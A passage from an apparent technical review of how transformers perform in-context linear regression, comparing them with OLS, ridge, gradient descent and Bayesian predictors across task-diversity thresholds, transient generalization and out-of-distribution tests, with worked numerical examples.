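The approximation also gets worse outside the range used in training. Liu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer, then tested it with the true weights, and so the labels, made ten times larger. Its squared error rose by a factor of 10⁸. The error of OLS, gradient descent or iterative Newton would have risen only 100-fold, because their predictions scale with the labels, so the transformer was not running any of them exactly.

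Liu and colleagues' conclusion that transformers do not learn standard numerical algorithms is right if running an algorithm means running it accurately on any input. But a transformer could follow the steps of GD++ or Newton approximately and still stop improving, because errors in its multiplications would eventually be as large as the corrections at each step. The plateau rules out an exact implementation but not an approximate one that works on the kinds of prompts seen in training.

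Changing the architecture is not enough to solve the problem. Liu and colleagues also studied networks built only from additions and multiplications, which can represent gradient descent almost exactly. Standard training still left a squared error of about 10⁻⁵, much of which they traced to random variation between training batches. Reducing that variation let them train three-layer networks to carry out one gradient step almost to the limit of numerical precision. Applied repeatedly, these networks reached a squared error of about 10⁻¹³ on least squares. They also trained networks to carry out up to four steps at once, with an error of 10⁻¹⁰. All of these networks, however, were trained on the results of gradient steps that the researchers had computed. Training on the final answers alone, as in the other experiments, has not yet produced an algorithm this accurate.

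## Tests with a finite set of training tasks

In the experiments so far, almost every training prompt had a new weight vector. The best predictor for the training data was therefore also the best predictor for new tasks, so we could not tell from the results which of the two the transformer had learned. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) separated the two predictors by training on a fixed list of M weight vectors, drawn once from a standard Gaussian. Each prompt used a vector picked at random from the list, with fresh inputs and label noise.

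### Two Bayesian predictors

If the task comes from the list, the Bayes-optimal predictor is dMMSE, short for discrete minimum mean squared error. It averages the training vectors, giving more weight to those that explain the labels better:

ŵ = p₁w₁ + … + p_M w_M, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − Xwᵢ‖²/2σ²)

The weights pᵢ sum to 1. If the task is instead a new draw from the Gaussian, the Bayes-optimal predictor is again ridge regression, here with λ = σ².

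Two training tasks are enough to show the difference between dMMSE and ridge. Let d = 2 and σ² = 0.25, and let the training vectors be (1, 0) and (0, 1). The prompt comes from a third task, (1, 0.5), and contains the examples x₁ = (1, 0), y₁ = 1 and x₂ = (0, 1), y₂ = 0.5, whose labels happen to have no noise. The training vectors have squared errors of 0.25 and 1.25 on these labels, so their weights are in the ratio exp(−0.5) to exp(−2.5), or 0.88 to 0.12, and the dMMSE estimate is (0.88, 0.12). Ridge divides both labels by 1.25 and returns (0.8, 0.4). The table also gives the estimates for prompts that repeat each example ten times.

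| Task behind the prompt | Copies of each example | dMMSE | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task (1, 0.5) | 1 | (0.88, 0.12) | (0.80, 0.40) |
| New task (1, 0.5) | 10 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.98, 0.49) |
| Training task (1, 0) | 10 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.98, 0.00) |

As the prompt from the new task gets longer, ridge approaches the true weights, while dMMSE settles on the nearest training vector. At the query (0, 1), where the correct answer is 0.5, ridge then predicts 0.49 and dMMSE predicts 0. On the long prompt from the training task, the two estimates differ by 0.02.

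### Where the two still differ when the list is long

The two predictors grow more alike as M increases, because a long list of draws from a Gaussian approximates the Gaussian well. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* that on any fixed prompt the dMMSE estimate converges to the ridge estimate. But how long the list must be for the two estimates to be close depends on the prompt.

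Before the first example, dMMSE predicts with the average of the training vectors and ridge predicts zero, so the mean squared gap is only 1/M per dimension. When M is large, many training vectors still fit after one or two examples, and their average stays close to the ridge estimate. The predictors diverge once only a few training vectors fit the examples. With eight dimensions and a noise variance of 0.25, this happens after about five examples for 2¹⁰ tasks and eight for 2¹⁵, by a rough count of the information in the labels. On training tasks, the gap then shrinks again because ridge also approaches the true weights.

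On new tasks, long prompts best separate dMMSE from ridge. A short calculation for the same setting shows that the nearest of 2¹⁵ training vectors is typically about 0.9 away from a new one. With 15 examples, ridge's estimate is only about 0.5 away from the new vector. The distance to the nearest training vector is proportional to M^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many tasks, and it shrinks even more slowly in higher dimensions. Experimenters can therefore still distinguish dMMSE from ridge when the list of training tasks is long enough to resemble a Gaussian for most other purposes.

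### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós and colleagues used that setting, with prompts of up to 16 examples. They tried lists of up to 2²⁰ (about a million) training tasks and trained an eight-layer transformer on 128 million prompts for each list. They measured the mean squared difference between the transformer's predictions and those of dMMSE and ridge, on both training tasks and new ones.

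With up to about 2⁶ training tasks, the transformer was as accurate as dMMSE on those tasks and much worse than ridge on new ones. With more training tasks, it became less like dMMSE and more like ridge on both kinds of task, and far more accurate than dMMSE on new ones.

This could simply mean that the transformer needed more training to memorize a longer list. To check, they kept the lists the same and trained on two and four times as many prompts.

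| Number of training tasks | Effect of more training prompts |
|---|---|
| Up to 2¹⁴ | Closer to dMMSE on training tasks |
| 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ | Also farther from ridge, on training tasks and new ones |
| 2¹⁵ or more | Closer to ridge, on training tasks and new ones |

The change between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks is the task-diversity threshold. The threshold was the same whether the extra prompts came from larger batches or more training steps. Even in the shortest runs, the transformer was trained on each of 2¹⁵ tasks about 3,900 times.

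They also trained a smaller, four-layer network on eight times the original amount of data. Its threshold lay between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks and didn't move with the extra training. For shorter task lists, the network came closest to ridge at a training step that grew roughly as M^0.47, then moved away from it. Above 2¹⁰ tasks, it kept getting closer to ridge until training ended. This is good evidence that the threshold isn't simply due to a lack of training, though no finite run can rule out a later change.

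The transformer might instead memorize the list imprecisely. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each training vector in the prior with a small round Gaussian centred on it, choosing the width that gave the lowest error on new tasks. With 2¹³ or more training tasks, the transformer did better than this smoothed version of dMMSE. This rules out a memory with the same round blur around every vector, but not one that blurs some directions more than others, which would need a separate test.

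They also tested tasks midway between pairs of training vectors, rescaled to a normal length. With 2⁵ training tasks, the transformer did no better than dMMSE on these tasks. With 2¹⁰ it beat dMMSE but not ridge, and with 2¹⁵ it did as well as ridge.

### What "non-Bayesian" means here

Ridge is itself a Bayesian predictor, but Raventós and colleagues use "non-Bayesian" in their title to mean that the transformer departs from the optimum for its actual training prior, which is the list. Above the threshold, its predictions are close to Bayes-optimal for the Gaussian behind the list, even though training tasks were drawn only from the list.

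This makes the match with ridge more informative than the one in the noise grid of Akyürek and colleagues, where the training loss favored ridge. Here the training loss favors dMMSE, because with 15 examples from a training task, ridge still has an error of about 0.03 per dimension that dMMSE almost entirely avoids. A transformer that predicts like ridge therefore has a higher training loss than one that predicts like dMMSE, so something other than the training loss must be pushing it towards ridge.

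Raventós and colleagues suspect some form of implicit regularization, meaning a preference for certain solutions that comes from the network or the training method. Adding explicit regularization through weight decay, which penalizes large network weights, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions above it less like ridge. Making the four-layer network deeper or wider raised the threshold, as expected if larger networks can memorize longer lists. Making the eight-layer network wider had no visible effect.

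The threshold also rises with the dimension. The next table includes the networks of Carroll and colleagues, who repeated the experiment.

| Network | Dimensions | Noise variance | Threshold (number of tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues, 4 layers | 8 | 0.25 | 2¹¹ to 2¹² |
| Raventós and colleagues, 8 layers | 8 | 0.25 | 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ |
| Raventós and colleagues, 12 layers | 8 | 0.25 | about 2¹⁴ |
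| Raventós and colleagues, 12 layers | 16 | 0.5 | about 2¹⁵ |
| Raventós and colleagues, 12 layers | 32 | 1 | about 2¹⁶ |
| Carroll and colleagues, 2 layers | 8 | 0.125 | between 128 and 362 |

From 8 to 32 dimensions, the threshold grows about as fast as the dimension. The number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible weight vectors grows exponentially, so dMMSE with 2²⁰ tasks becomes steadily less like ridge as the dimension rises. But the transformer trained on 2²⁰ tasks stayed close to ridge throughout.

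The last row is not strictly comparable with the others, because Carroll and colleagues located the threshold by checking which predictor the fully trained network resembled, rather than by the effect of more training. But a difference this large suggests that the threshold depends heavily on the network and its training, and so that a figure such as 2¹⁴ is not a fixed property of linear regression.

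When Raventós and colleagues drew the list from a Laplace distribution instead of a Gaussian, the threshold again fell between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks. Their reference for new tasks in this case was a transformer trained on an unlimited supply of Laplace tasks.

### Transient generalization

Just below the threshold, a transformer can learn to predict like ridge and later lose that ability. Carroll and colleagues credit Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal with first observing this in linear regression, and call it "transient ridge". Other researchers have seen the general phenomenon, called transient generalization, in classification.

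Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on lists of 1 to 2¹⁵ tasks and tracked their error on new tasks. For lists of 16 to 128 tasks, the error first fell towards ridge's error and then rose to dMMSE's. With 128 tasks, it was lowest after 14,700 of the 150,000 training steps. Transformers trained on very short lists went straight to dMMSE, and those trained on 362 or more tasks went to ridge and stayed there. Those trained on 182 or 256 tasks ended up between the two.

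Carroll and colleagues also looked for patterns without choosing any reference learners in advance. They collected every network's predictions on the same 512 prompts at about 2,200 points in training, and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the predictions varied most. The second direction tracked the difference between dMMSE and ridge, and networks trained on task lists of intermediate length bent towards ridge on their way to dMMSE. The first two directions accounted for only 27.5% of the variation, so the networks also differed in ways these directions don't capture. They warn that principal component analysis can produce such bends even from random drift, but they trust this one because it coincides with the turn in the error on new tasks.

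Their explanation is a trade-off between accuracy and complexity that changes during training. It comes from a result about Bayesian inference over a network's weights. With n training examples, the cost of a solution is approximately

n × loss + λ log n

where λ (unrelated to the ridge penalty) is the local learning coefficient, roughly the number of parameters that the solution effectively uses. Because n grows faster than log n, a simple solution with a slightly higher loss can have the lower cost at first and the higher cost later. Ridge needs no list, so it could be the simpler solution when M is large, while dMMSE always has the lower loss on training tasks.

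Carroll and colleagues estimated λ for the trained networks by measuring how much small random changes to the weights raised the loss. For networks that ended near dMMSE, λ increased with the length of the list and passed the value for ridge at about the list length where transience began, as the explanation predicts. But λ stopped rising once the list had more than 32 tasks, although a true dMMSE predictor has to store more vectors as the list grows. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may approximate dMMSE incompletely.

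The Bayesian theory also predicts that every network trained on a finite list of tasks will eventually reach dMMSE, because the more accurate solution always becomes more probable in the end. Carroll and colleagues saw no sign of this above the threshold. The possible reasons they consider are limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to keep learning, and a real difference between Bayesian inference and gradient-based training, but they do not settle on any of them.

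### A shifting blend of the two predictors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turn a similar trade-off into a formula for the transformer's predictions. They model each prediction as a blend:

prediction = p × dMMSE + (1 − p) × ridge

The share p depends on the number of training steps N and on the length of the list, but not on the prompt. They compute it from the log-odds η = log(p/(1 − p)):

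η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − (log 2)(K_D^β − K_R^β)

ΔL is how much lower dMMSE's training loss is than ridge's, and K_D and K_R are the complexities of dMMSE and ridge. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate each complexity by compressing the predictor's code and data, which for dMMSE include the list of training tasks. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and p is close to 0. As N grows, the loss term comes to outweigh the complexity term, which produces transient generalization. A longer list makes ΔL smaller and K_D larger, and both changes delay the switch from ridge to dMMSE.

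The formula's only free parameters are α, β and γ. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them to the predictions of 11 training runs at some combinations of N and list length, then checked the formula on other combinations. They repeated this for different network widths, prompt lengths and task dimensions. They also applied it to a classification problem and to a balls-and-urns problem, where the model has to infer the proportions of different balls in an urn from a sequence of draws.

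The average R² for linear regression was 0.97. For classification, the formula agreed with the transformer 92% of the time on average, and for balls and urns the average rank correlation was 0.97. The transformer's relative distance is 0 if its predictions match ridge and 1 if they match dMMSE. The correlation between this distance and p was 0.99 for regression, 0.98 for classification and 0.99 for balls and urns.

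The R² for regression is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two predictors agree on much of any long prompt from a training task. With 64 examples in eight dimensions and a noise variance of 0.25, a short calculation gives ridge alone an R² of about 0.9, even against a dMMSE predictor that knows the task from the start. The correlation with relative distance is stronger evidence, since that measure divides by the gap between the predictors. But the transformer is close to one predictor or the other at most combinations of N and list length, so a formula that only put the boundary in the right place would still score well. The best support for the formula is that three numbers fitted to some runs predict the boundary in others.

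Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim by Raventós and colleagues that, above the threshold, more training only brings the transformer closer to ridge. In the balls-and-urns experiments, relative distance kept moving slowly towards the memorizing predictor (the counterpart of dMMSE), even for long lists. Both observations can be true of the same network. Suppose the two predictors are 1 apart, and the transformer is at first 2.0 from ridge and 2.2 from dMMSE. If further training reduces these distances to 0.7 and 0.8, the transformer is much closer to ridge than before, but its relative distance has moved towards dMMSE, from 0.40 to 0.45.

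They disagree more about whether the threshold is permanent. Wurgaft and colleagues interpret it as the longest list that the transformer has had time to memorize. The time needed grows faster than the length of the list, and could become practically infinite once the two predictors are nearly the same. The four-layer network's threshold did not move with eight times the data, which is some evidence against this interpretation. However, the list lengths differed by factors of two, so a slow enough shift could have been missed.

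### One procedure or two?

A network that fits the blend well might have one mechanism for recalling training tasks and another for ridge regression, and add their outputs. It could also be a single Bayesian predictor. If the predictor's prior gives probability 1/2 to the list and 1/2 to the Gaussian, its posterior mean is p × dMMSE + (1 − p) × ridge, where p is the probability, given the prompt, that the task is on the list.

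In this case p depends on the prompt. For the list (1, 0) and (0, 1), with ten copies of each example as before, p is 0.97 if the labels come from the training task (1, 0) and 0.20 if they come from the new task (1, 0.5). The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues requires the same p for both prompts. One could test this by estimating p separately for training tasks and new tasks, and for short and long prompts. Their fits use only prompts from training tasks, and they name new tasks as an important next step.

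Even a constant p would not show which mechanism the network uses. A network can compute a weighted average from two separate parts, or it can compute the same function without representing either predictor on its own. Wurgaft and colleagues deliberately do not use the network's weights, which makes their success at prediction more striking but also means that their results provide little evidence about the network's internal computation.

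The blend can also leave out predictors that matter in other problems. Park and colleagues, cited by Wurgaft and colleagues, trained transformers on a finite set of Markov chains, in which each symbol depends only on the one before it, and found four predictors. These differ in whether they recall a training chain or infer a new one, and in whether they use the frequencies of single symbols or of pairs. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) instead recovers each model's implicit prior and posterior from data the model generated. It finds the threshold and transient generalization in both regression and Markov chains.

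Some evidence comes from the weights. Raventós and colleagues averaged the weights of a four-layer network trained on a finite list of tasks with those of one trained on unlimited tasks. When the list had about 2¹³ tasks or more, the averaged network had almost as low a training loss as the originals, while for shorter lists the loss rose sharply. This suggests that networks above the threshold learn much the same solution as networks trained on unlimited tasks. It doesn't show what happens in networks whose predictions fall between dMMSE and ridge, where it matters most whether the network runs one procedure or two. A more direct test would be to disable parts of such a network and see whether its predictions on new tasks move all the way to dMMSE or all the way to ridge.

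## Tests on inputs outside the training distribution

The OLS formula, ŵ = S⁺Xᵀy, is the same whatever distribution the inputs come from, so it works for inputs of any size and in any set of directions. A transformer that runs OLS should be just as general. Several groups have tested this with out-of-distribution prompts, which are drawn from a different distribution than the training prompts.

We can make the expectation more exact by changing a prompt in ways that shouldn't change the answer. If we rotate every input, including the query, and keep the labels, OLS rotates its weight estimate in the same way, so its prediction stays the same. The predictions of ridge, gradient descent from zero and iterative Newton also stay the same, because their shrinkage factors depend only on the eigenvalues of S, which a rotation preserves. A transformer whose prediction changes a lot under rotation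 therefore differs from all four.

Rescaling the inputs separates the four candidates. If we triple every input and keep the labels, OLS divides its weights by three and its predictions don't change. But the eigenvalues of S become nine times larger. Gradient descent with η = 0.1 recovers the weight along a direction with eigenvalue 10 in a single step. After tripling, the eigenvalue is 90, and each step multiplies the remaining gap by −8, so the estimate diverges. Newton's method started from αS has the same problem if α is fixed. A network could therefore run an iterative method with constants suited to its training inputs and still fail on larger ones.

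*A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Ahuja and Lopez-Paz, 2023) separates shifts that only make different prompts more common from shifts that change the best prediction for a given prompt. Adding label noise is a shift of the second kind because it changes the best prediction from OLS to ridge, and training without noise gives a network no information about that change.

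### Altered prompts for a network trained on standard Gaussians

Garg and colleagues tested their network on eight kinds of altered prompt. They divided the squared errors by 20, the number of dimensions, so that always predicting zero scores about 1 on ordinary prompts. They kept the average squared length of the inputs the same as in training, except when testing scale. The table gives the errors they report for three of these kinds.

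| Test prompts | 10 examples | 20 examples | 40 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as training | not given | 0.02 | 0.0006 |
| All inputs in a random 10-dimensional subspace | 0.036 | 0.0014 | 0.00057 |
| Example inputs share one pattern of signs | not given | 0.062 | 0.004 |
| Query equal to one of the examples | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

The subspace result looks like good evidence for OLS, although such prompts were not entirely new to the network. With 10 to 20 examples in a 10-dimensional subspace, some inputs are linear combinations of others, and a method that couldn't handle this would make large errors. But Garg and colleagues began training with all but five input coordinates set to zero and 11 examples per prompt, and added a coordinate every 2,000 steps. Training had also covered every direction of the 20-dimensional space.

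In the sign test, each coordinate has the same sign in all the examples, while the query is an ordinary Gaussian input. A nearest-neighbour method does badly because the query is far from every example. The network does much better, though its error with 40 examples is about seven times higher than usual. The shared signs give the inputs a nonzero mean, and their second-moment matrix has a condition number of about 36, compared with 1 in training.

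A stronger test of conditioning used inputs whose covariance had randomly chosen eigenvectors and an i-th eigenvalue proportional to 1/i², giving a condition number of 400. The network matched OLS up to 10 examples, after which its error levelled off while that of OLS kept falling. The ten directions with the least variance contain only 3% of the total input variance, so the error of a network that ignored them completely would level off at about 0.03. Unlike OLS, ridge and an iterative method that stops early both neglect low-variance directions in this way.

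Garg and colleagues also added noise of variance 1 to the labels. The error of OLS then peaks near 20 examples, where S usually has an eigenvalue close to zero and OLS divides the noise by it. The error of ridge with λ = 1, the best predictor for these prompts, has no such peak. The network's error does, and it follows the error of OLS closely except near the peak. Agreement with OLS is more informative here than on the training distribution, because the network makes the same kind of mistake as OLS where OLS is far from optimal.

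Hill and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, training on noisy labels and testing without noise. Their network was about as accurate as ridge and less accurate than OLS. In both experiments, the network seems to have kept the penalty that suited its training data.

The last two of the eight tests are weaker evidence of which learner the network resembles. When the query was perpendicular to all the examples, the network predicted nearly zero, as all four learners do. When the query matched an example, the network almost reproduced its label, even with 10 examples, where the error on an ordinary query would be about 0.5. OLS reproduces the label when it can fit every example exactly, but copying the label of the nearest example gives the same answer.

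### Larger and smaller inputs

One of the remaining two tests rescaled the true weights, and the other rescaled all the inputs. Both changes multiply the labels by the scaling factor, but only rescaling the inputs changes S. The errors below are for 40 examples, which are enough for OLS to make no error at any scale.

| Factor | Weights rescaled | Inputs rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
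| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

Rescaling the inputs does far more damage than rescaling the weights, so the size of the labels can't be the main cause. An iterative method with fixed constants would show the same asymmetry, since its convergence depends on S and not on the weights. But slow convergence can't explain the whole pattern. If the errors are divided by 20 here, as elsewhere in the paper, ignoring the prompt and always predicting zero would give an error of about 0.11 when the inputs are a third of their usual size. An iterative method that had barely begun to converge would have at most that error, but the network's error is 0.30.

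Tripling the weights also makes the network less accurate. The error of a learner that is linear in the labels would rise from 0.0006 to 0.0054, but the network's error rises to 0.0278. Liu and colleagues multiplied the weights by ten and found a much larger excess over the error expected of a linear learner.

A theorem by Zhang, Frei and Bartlett from 2023 shows how a sensitivity to the inputs arises in the simplest case, a single layer of linear attention. As we saw, the layer estimates the weights as ΓXᵀy/n, where Γ is a matrix fixed in training. They prove that gradient-based training, from suitable starting weights, finds the best such layer. If the training inputs have covariance Λ and the prompts have n examples, this layer has

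Γ = [(1 + 1/n)Λ + (tr Λ/n)I]⁻¹

where tr Λ is the sum of the eigenvalues of Λ. For long training prompts, Γ is close to Λ⁻¹.

Now suppose the test inputs have a different covariance, Λ′. On a long prompt, Xᵀy/n approaches Λ′w, so the layer's estimate approaches Λ⁻¹Λ′w. This equals w for every task only if the two covariances are the same. If we train on standard Gaussian inputs and then double them, the estimated weights are four times too large. If instead the inputs have a variance of 0.1 along one direction, the estimated weight in that direction is a tenth of its true value. Adding examples doesn't help, because the estimate converges to the wrong vector.

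OLS and ridge compute a new inverse from each prompt's S, so on long prompts both approach w for any covariance under which the inputs cover every direction. The theorem therefore rules out both as descriptions of this layer. The layer adapts to larger weights because its estimate is linear in w, and to larger queries because its prediction is linear in x. Like the much larger network of Garg and colleagues, it is therefore robust to larger weights and queries but sensitive to a change in covariance.

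Training on prompts with many different covariances doesn't fix the problem for a single layer, since no fixed Γ can invert all of them. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett found that larger transformers with softmax attention perform better.

Hill and colleagues also rescaled inputs, using factors from 0.5 to 10, and their network's error rose quickly outside the training scale. A second network, trained on a mixture of inputs at one, two and three times the usual size, degraded much less. Garg and colleagues also found large errors when they rescaled whole prompts, as in the table above. Hill and colleagues write that the earlier paper rescaled only the final input, the query, and left the examples unchanged, but that describes only one of its experiments, in which the error hardly changed when the query was doubled or made 16 times smaller.

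### Inputs with a different mean

Ahuja and Lopez-Paz shifted the test inputs instead of rescaling them. They trained on standard Gaussian inputs in 10 dimensions and tested on inputs with a mean of 2 or 4 in every coordinate. They compared transformers of 12 and 16 layers with set-based networks, which process each example separately, average the results, and combine the average with the query. A set-based network, like OLS, gives the same answer whatever the order of the examples, so one might expect it to do well on regression.

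On the training distribution, transformers and set-based networks both learned from the examples, but the transformers came closer to ordinary least squares. When the mean shifted to 2, the transformers got worse gradually, while the set-based networks became erratic. At a mean of 4, neither kind could learn the task from its examples. A network's rank on the training distribution did not predict its rank after the shift.

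This shift makes the inputs longer, and the shared mean stretches them along one direction. The average squared length of an input rises from 10 to 50 for the smaller shift and to 170 for the larger one, while the condition number of the second-moment matrix rises from 1 to 41 and 161, respectively. Neither change is a problem for OLS. The experiment doesn't show which one caused the failure. A test with the same mean but shorter inputs would help to separate them.

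### Directions absent from training

In all the tests so far, the network had at least seen every direction during training. Hill and colleagues removed half of the directions. They worked in 20 dimensions with 40 examples per prompt and no label noise. They picked a random 10-dimensional subspace, A, and projected every training input onto it, while the true weights remained Gaussian in all 20 dimensions. Their network had the same size as that of Garg and colleagues. They tested it on three kinds of prompt:

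- inputs in the training subspace A;
- inputs in B, the 10-dimensional subspace perpendicular to A;
- inputs in the full 20-dimensional space.

The first two kinds of prompt are equally easy for OLS, because a rotation that carries A onto B turns one kind into the other without changing OLS's predictions. The network did well in A, but its error was far higher in B and in the full space. Training for up to three times as many steps or changing the weight decay made little difference to its performance.

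Hill and colleagues then moved the inputs gradually from A to B by taking t times the part in A plus (1 − t) times the part in B. The error rose steadily as t fell from 1 to 0. They used these prompts to test whether the network simply ignores the part of each input in B and runs OLS on the rest. As a control, they projected the inputs onto A, kept the original labels and fitted by OLS. The control also makes errors, because it can't account for the part of each label that comes from B. But its errors differ from the network's, so the network isn't running OLS on the part of the input in A.

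This experiment also counts against a Bayesian description. With Gaussian weights and no noise, the posterior mean is the minimum-norm OLS solution for any inputs, including those in B. But the training labels never depend on the weights in B, so the training data provides no evidence that those weights are Gaussian. A Bayesian learner that assumed they were zero would fit the training data equally well and would predict zero in B, as the projected-OLS control does.

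Hill and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't involve distribution shift. Even in A, once there are enough examples to determine the answer, the network's error is several orders of magnitude larger than that of OLS. They conclude that transformers don't emulate least squares even on the training distribution. This precision gap, described earlier, rules out an exact implementation of OLS but not an approximate one.

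For each prompt, Hill and colleagues also collected the network's hidden states just before the final readout into a matrix and computed its singular vectors, the directions in which the states are largest. On prompts from A, the first two were almost the same every time. They used this regularity to define a region that should contain 95% of ordinary prompts. It contained 94% of new prompts from A but only 19% of prompts from B. For a network trained on the full space, the figures were 91% and 93%. Prompts that departed more from the usual pattern had larger errors.

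These measurements help detect unfamiliar prompts. They are less useful for identifying the algorithm because the states come from the end of the computation. The final state would be unusual whether the network processed its inputs incorrectly at the start or its later layers failed.

### Training on part of the task space

Hill and colleagues repeated the experiment with the roles of inputs and weights exchanged. The inputs now covered all 20 dimensions, but the true weights in training always lay in A. The network again failed on tasks with weights in B. Hill and colleagues regard the two results as equivalent.

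The two failures have different implications, however. If the weights always lie in A, the best predictor uses this restriction and needs only 10 noiseless examples to find them, whereas OLS needs 20. When Hill and colleagues set the dimension of A to 5, 10 and 15, the network's error on training tasks levelled off after about that many examples, so it had learned to use the restriction. The best predictor for those tasks never puts any weight outside A, so it must fail on tasks from B. The network's failure on those tasks is therefore evidence against OLS but fits the Bayesian account, whereas its failure with restricted inputs counts against both.

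The paper also reports that the component of the network's induced weights in A was, on average, about nine times longer than the component in B. This is hard to interpret without the true weights for comparison. On training tasks, OLS would show an even larger contrast, because the true weights have no component in B.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, restricted the tasks less severely. They drew 10-dimensional weight vectors of length 1 from a cap of the sphere, the set of vectors within an angle φ of a fixed one. They trained a 10-layer transformer for each value of φ from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, with 50 examples per prompt, and measured its error on weight vectors from narrow bands at different angles from the centre of the cap. The inputs had the same distribution as in training and the labels were their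 usual size, so only the direction of the weights was new.

Without label noise, networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Those trained on wider caps did about equally well everywhere, even on tasks almost opposite the cap's centre. With label noise of variance 0.25, the threshold was about 135°.

The networks that generalized fully had very few tasks left to generalize to. In 10 dimensions most vectors are nearly perpendicular to any given one, so by a short calculation a 120° cap contains 94% of the sphere and a 135° cap contains more than 99%. But the share of the sphere covered can't set the threshold, because the change also came at about 120° in three dimensions, where such a cap covers only 75%. Networks with two, three and ten layers also changed at the same angle.

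We can learn more about the algorithm from the networks below the threshold. A learner that is linear in the labels and correct on every noiseless task in a cap must also be correct on those outside it, because even a narrow cap contains 10 linearly independent weight vectors, and every other weight vector is a linear combination of them. A network that succeeds inside its cap and fails outside must therefore respond to the labels nonlinearly. This rules out OLS, ridge, gradient descent from zero and iterative Newton without comparing their predictions with the network's.

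The obvious alternative to OLS is the Bayes-optimal predictor for tasks from the cap, which is nonlinear. On short prompts, networks trained on narrower caps beat OLS inside the cap, as a learner with a good prior should. But outside the cap, networks trained on caps of 45° or more beat the Bayes-optimal predictor, which can get no closer to such a task than the nearest part of the cap. A 45° cap contains less than 1% of the sphere, so these networks generalized considerably. They also handled weight vectors shorter than any in training. They were therefore neither running OLS nor using the training prior exactly.

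Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of distinct training tasks from 4 to 2,048, which connects their result to the task-diversity threshold. Networks trained on few tasks fitted only those tasks. Networks trained on many tasks could solve new tasks within the cap if it was narrow, and new tasks anywhere if it was wide. They needed fewer tasks to generalize outside the cap when it was wider. The change from a specialized to a general solution also appeared in classification and in regression on small neural networks, at angles between 60° and 135°.

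Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* that the training tasks don't have to fill most of the space for a model to generalize beyond them. They study tasks whose weights lie in low-dimensional subspaces, and measure distribution shift by the angle between the training and test subspaces. For a single layer of linear attention, they prove that the error depends on this angle if the training tasks come from a single Gaussian. If the tasks come from a union of several subspaces, the layer can generalize to tasks at all angles, including tasks with zero probability in training.

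A simple case shows why this can happen. With standard Gaussian inputs, the best Γ depends on the training tasks only through the average of wwᵀ. Suppose there are 20 dimensions and 40 examples. If all the training weights lie in A, the best layer keeps on average 78% of the true weight in A and none in B. If half lie in A and half in B, it keeps 66% in every direction, so it works equally well on a task with weights in both subspaces, although it trained on no such task. These figures come from minimising the layer's expected error, not from an experiment.

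The argument relies on the layer being linear in the labels, so it doesn't automatically apply to deeper networks. Kwon and colleagues report that GPT-2 models behave the same way. This is more surprising, because the Bayes-optimal predictor for such training tasks would infer which subspace a task came from and fail on a mixture of subspaces. A deep network that succeeds on mixtures has therefore learned something more general than its training data required.

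### What a failure shows

Hill and colleagues conclude that OLS, gradient descent and similar rules can't explain how transformers generalize. All the reference learners treat A and B alike, so the failure in B counts against each of them if the claim is that the network matches the learner on all inputs. Earlier papers didn't always claim this much. Garg and colleagues inferred from their main result only that their network had learned a method that works well on prompts like those in training.

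Defenders of the OLS account can make two replies. One is that training doesn't determine what a network does on prompts it never encounters. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz prove that minimising the training loss fixes the predictions only on the support of the training distribution, the prompts that could occur in training. Prompts from B lie outside the support, so a network can have the lowest possible training loss whatever it predicts on them.

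This reply works less well for shifts in mean or scale. A Gaussian gives some probability to every region, so a network with continuous predictions and exactly minimal loss would match OLS on those prompts too. In practice, such prompts are too rare in training to matter. In 10 dimensions, only about one training input in four million has a norm as large as that of the average input in the milder test of Ahuja and Lopez-Paz. Garg and colleagues found that retraining with a different random seed greatly changed the errors on rescaled inputs, even in 10 dimensions. We would expect this if training hardly constrains the network on those inputs.

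The reply explains how a well-trained network can fail, but it also weakens the claim that the network learned OLS as a general procedure. A network that had done so would get the right answer in B without being trained to. If the network's behavior in B is arbitrary, we can only claim that it agrees with OLS on prompts like those in training.

The other reply is that the network does run a general procedure, but handles inputs incorrectly when they lie in directions absent from its training data. A single layer of linear attention shows that this is possible. If we train it on inputs in A, the loss depends only on the part of Γ that acts within A, and gradient descent leaves the part that acts within B at its random starting value. The trained layer still takes a gradient step on every prompt, but in B the step uses the random part of Γ, so the predictions there are poor.

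In the larger networks, the first operation multiplies each input by a matrix that turns its 20 numbers into 256. Training on inputs from A does nothing to make this matrix treat B in the same way. The labels add to the problem because they pass through the same matrix, as vectors with the label in the first coordinate and zeros elsewhere. That coordinate generally lies partly in B, so what the later layers receive for an input from B may partly resemble a label.

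The projected-OLS control doesn't rule out this reply, because it assumes that the input matrix deletes the unfamiliar part of each input. A matrix that wasn't trained on that part is more likely to mix it with the familiar part. Suppose a network with two-dimensional inputs was trained only on inputs along the first axis, and its input layer turns (x₁, x₂) into the single number x₁ + 0.5x₂. The true weights are (1, 1), and the examples are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with label 1. The later layers receive 1 and 0.5, and least squares on these values gives a weight of 1.5/1.25 = 1.2.

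| Query | True label | Projected OLS | OLS after the faulty input layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
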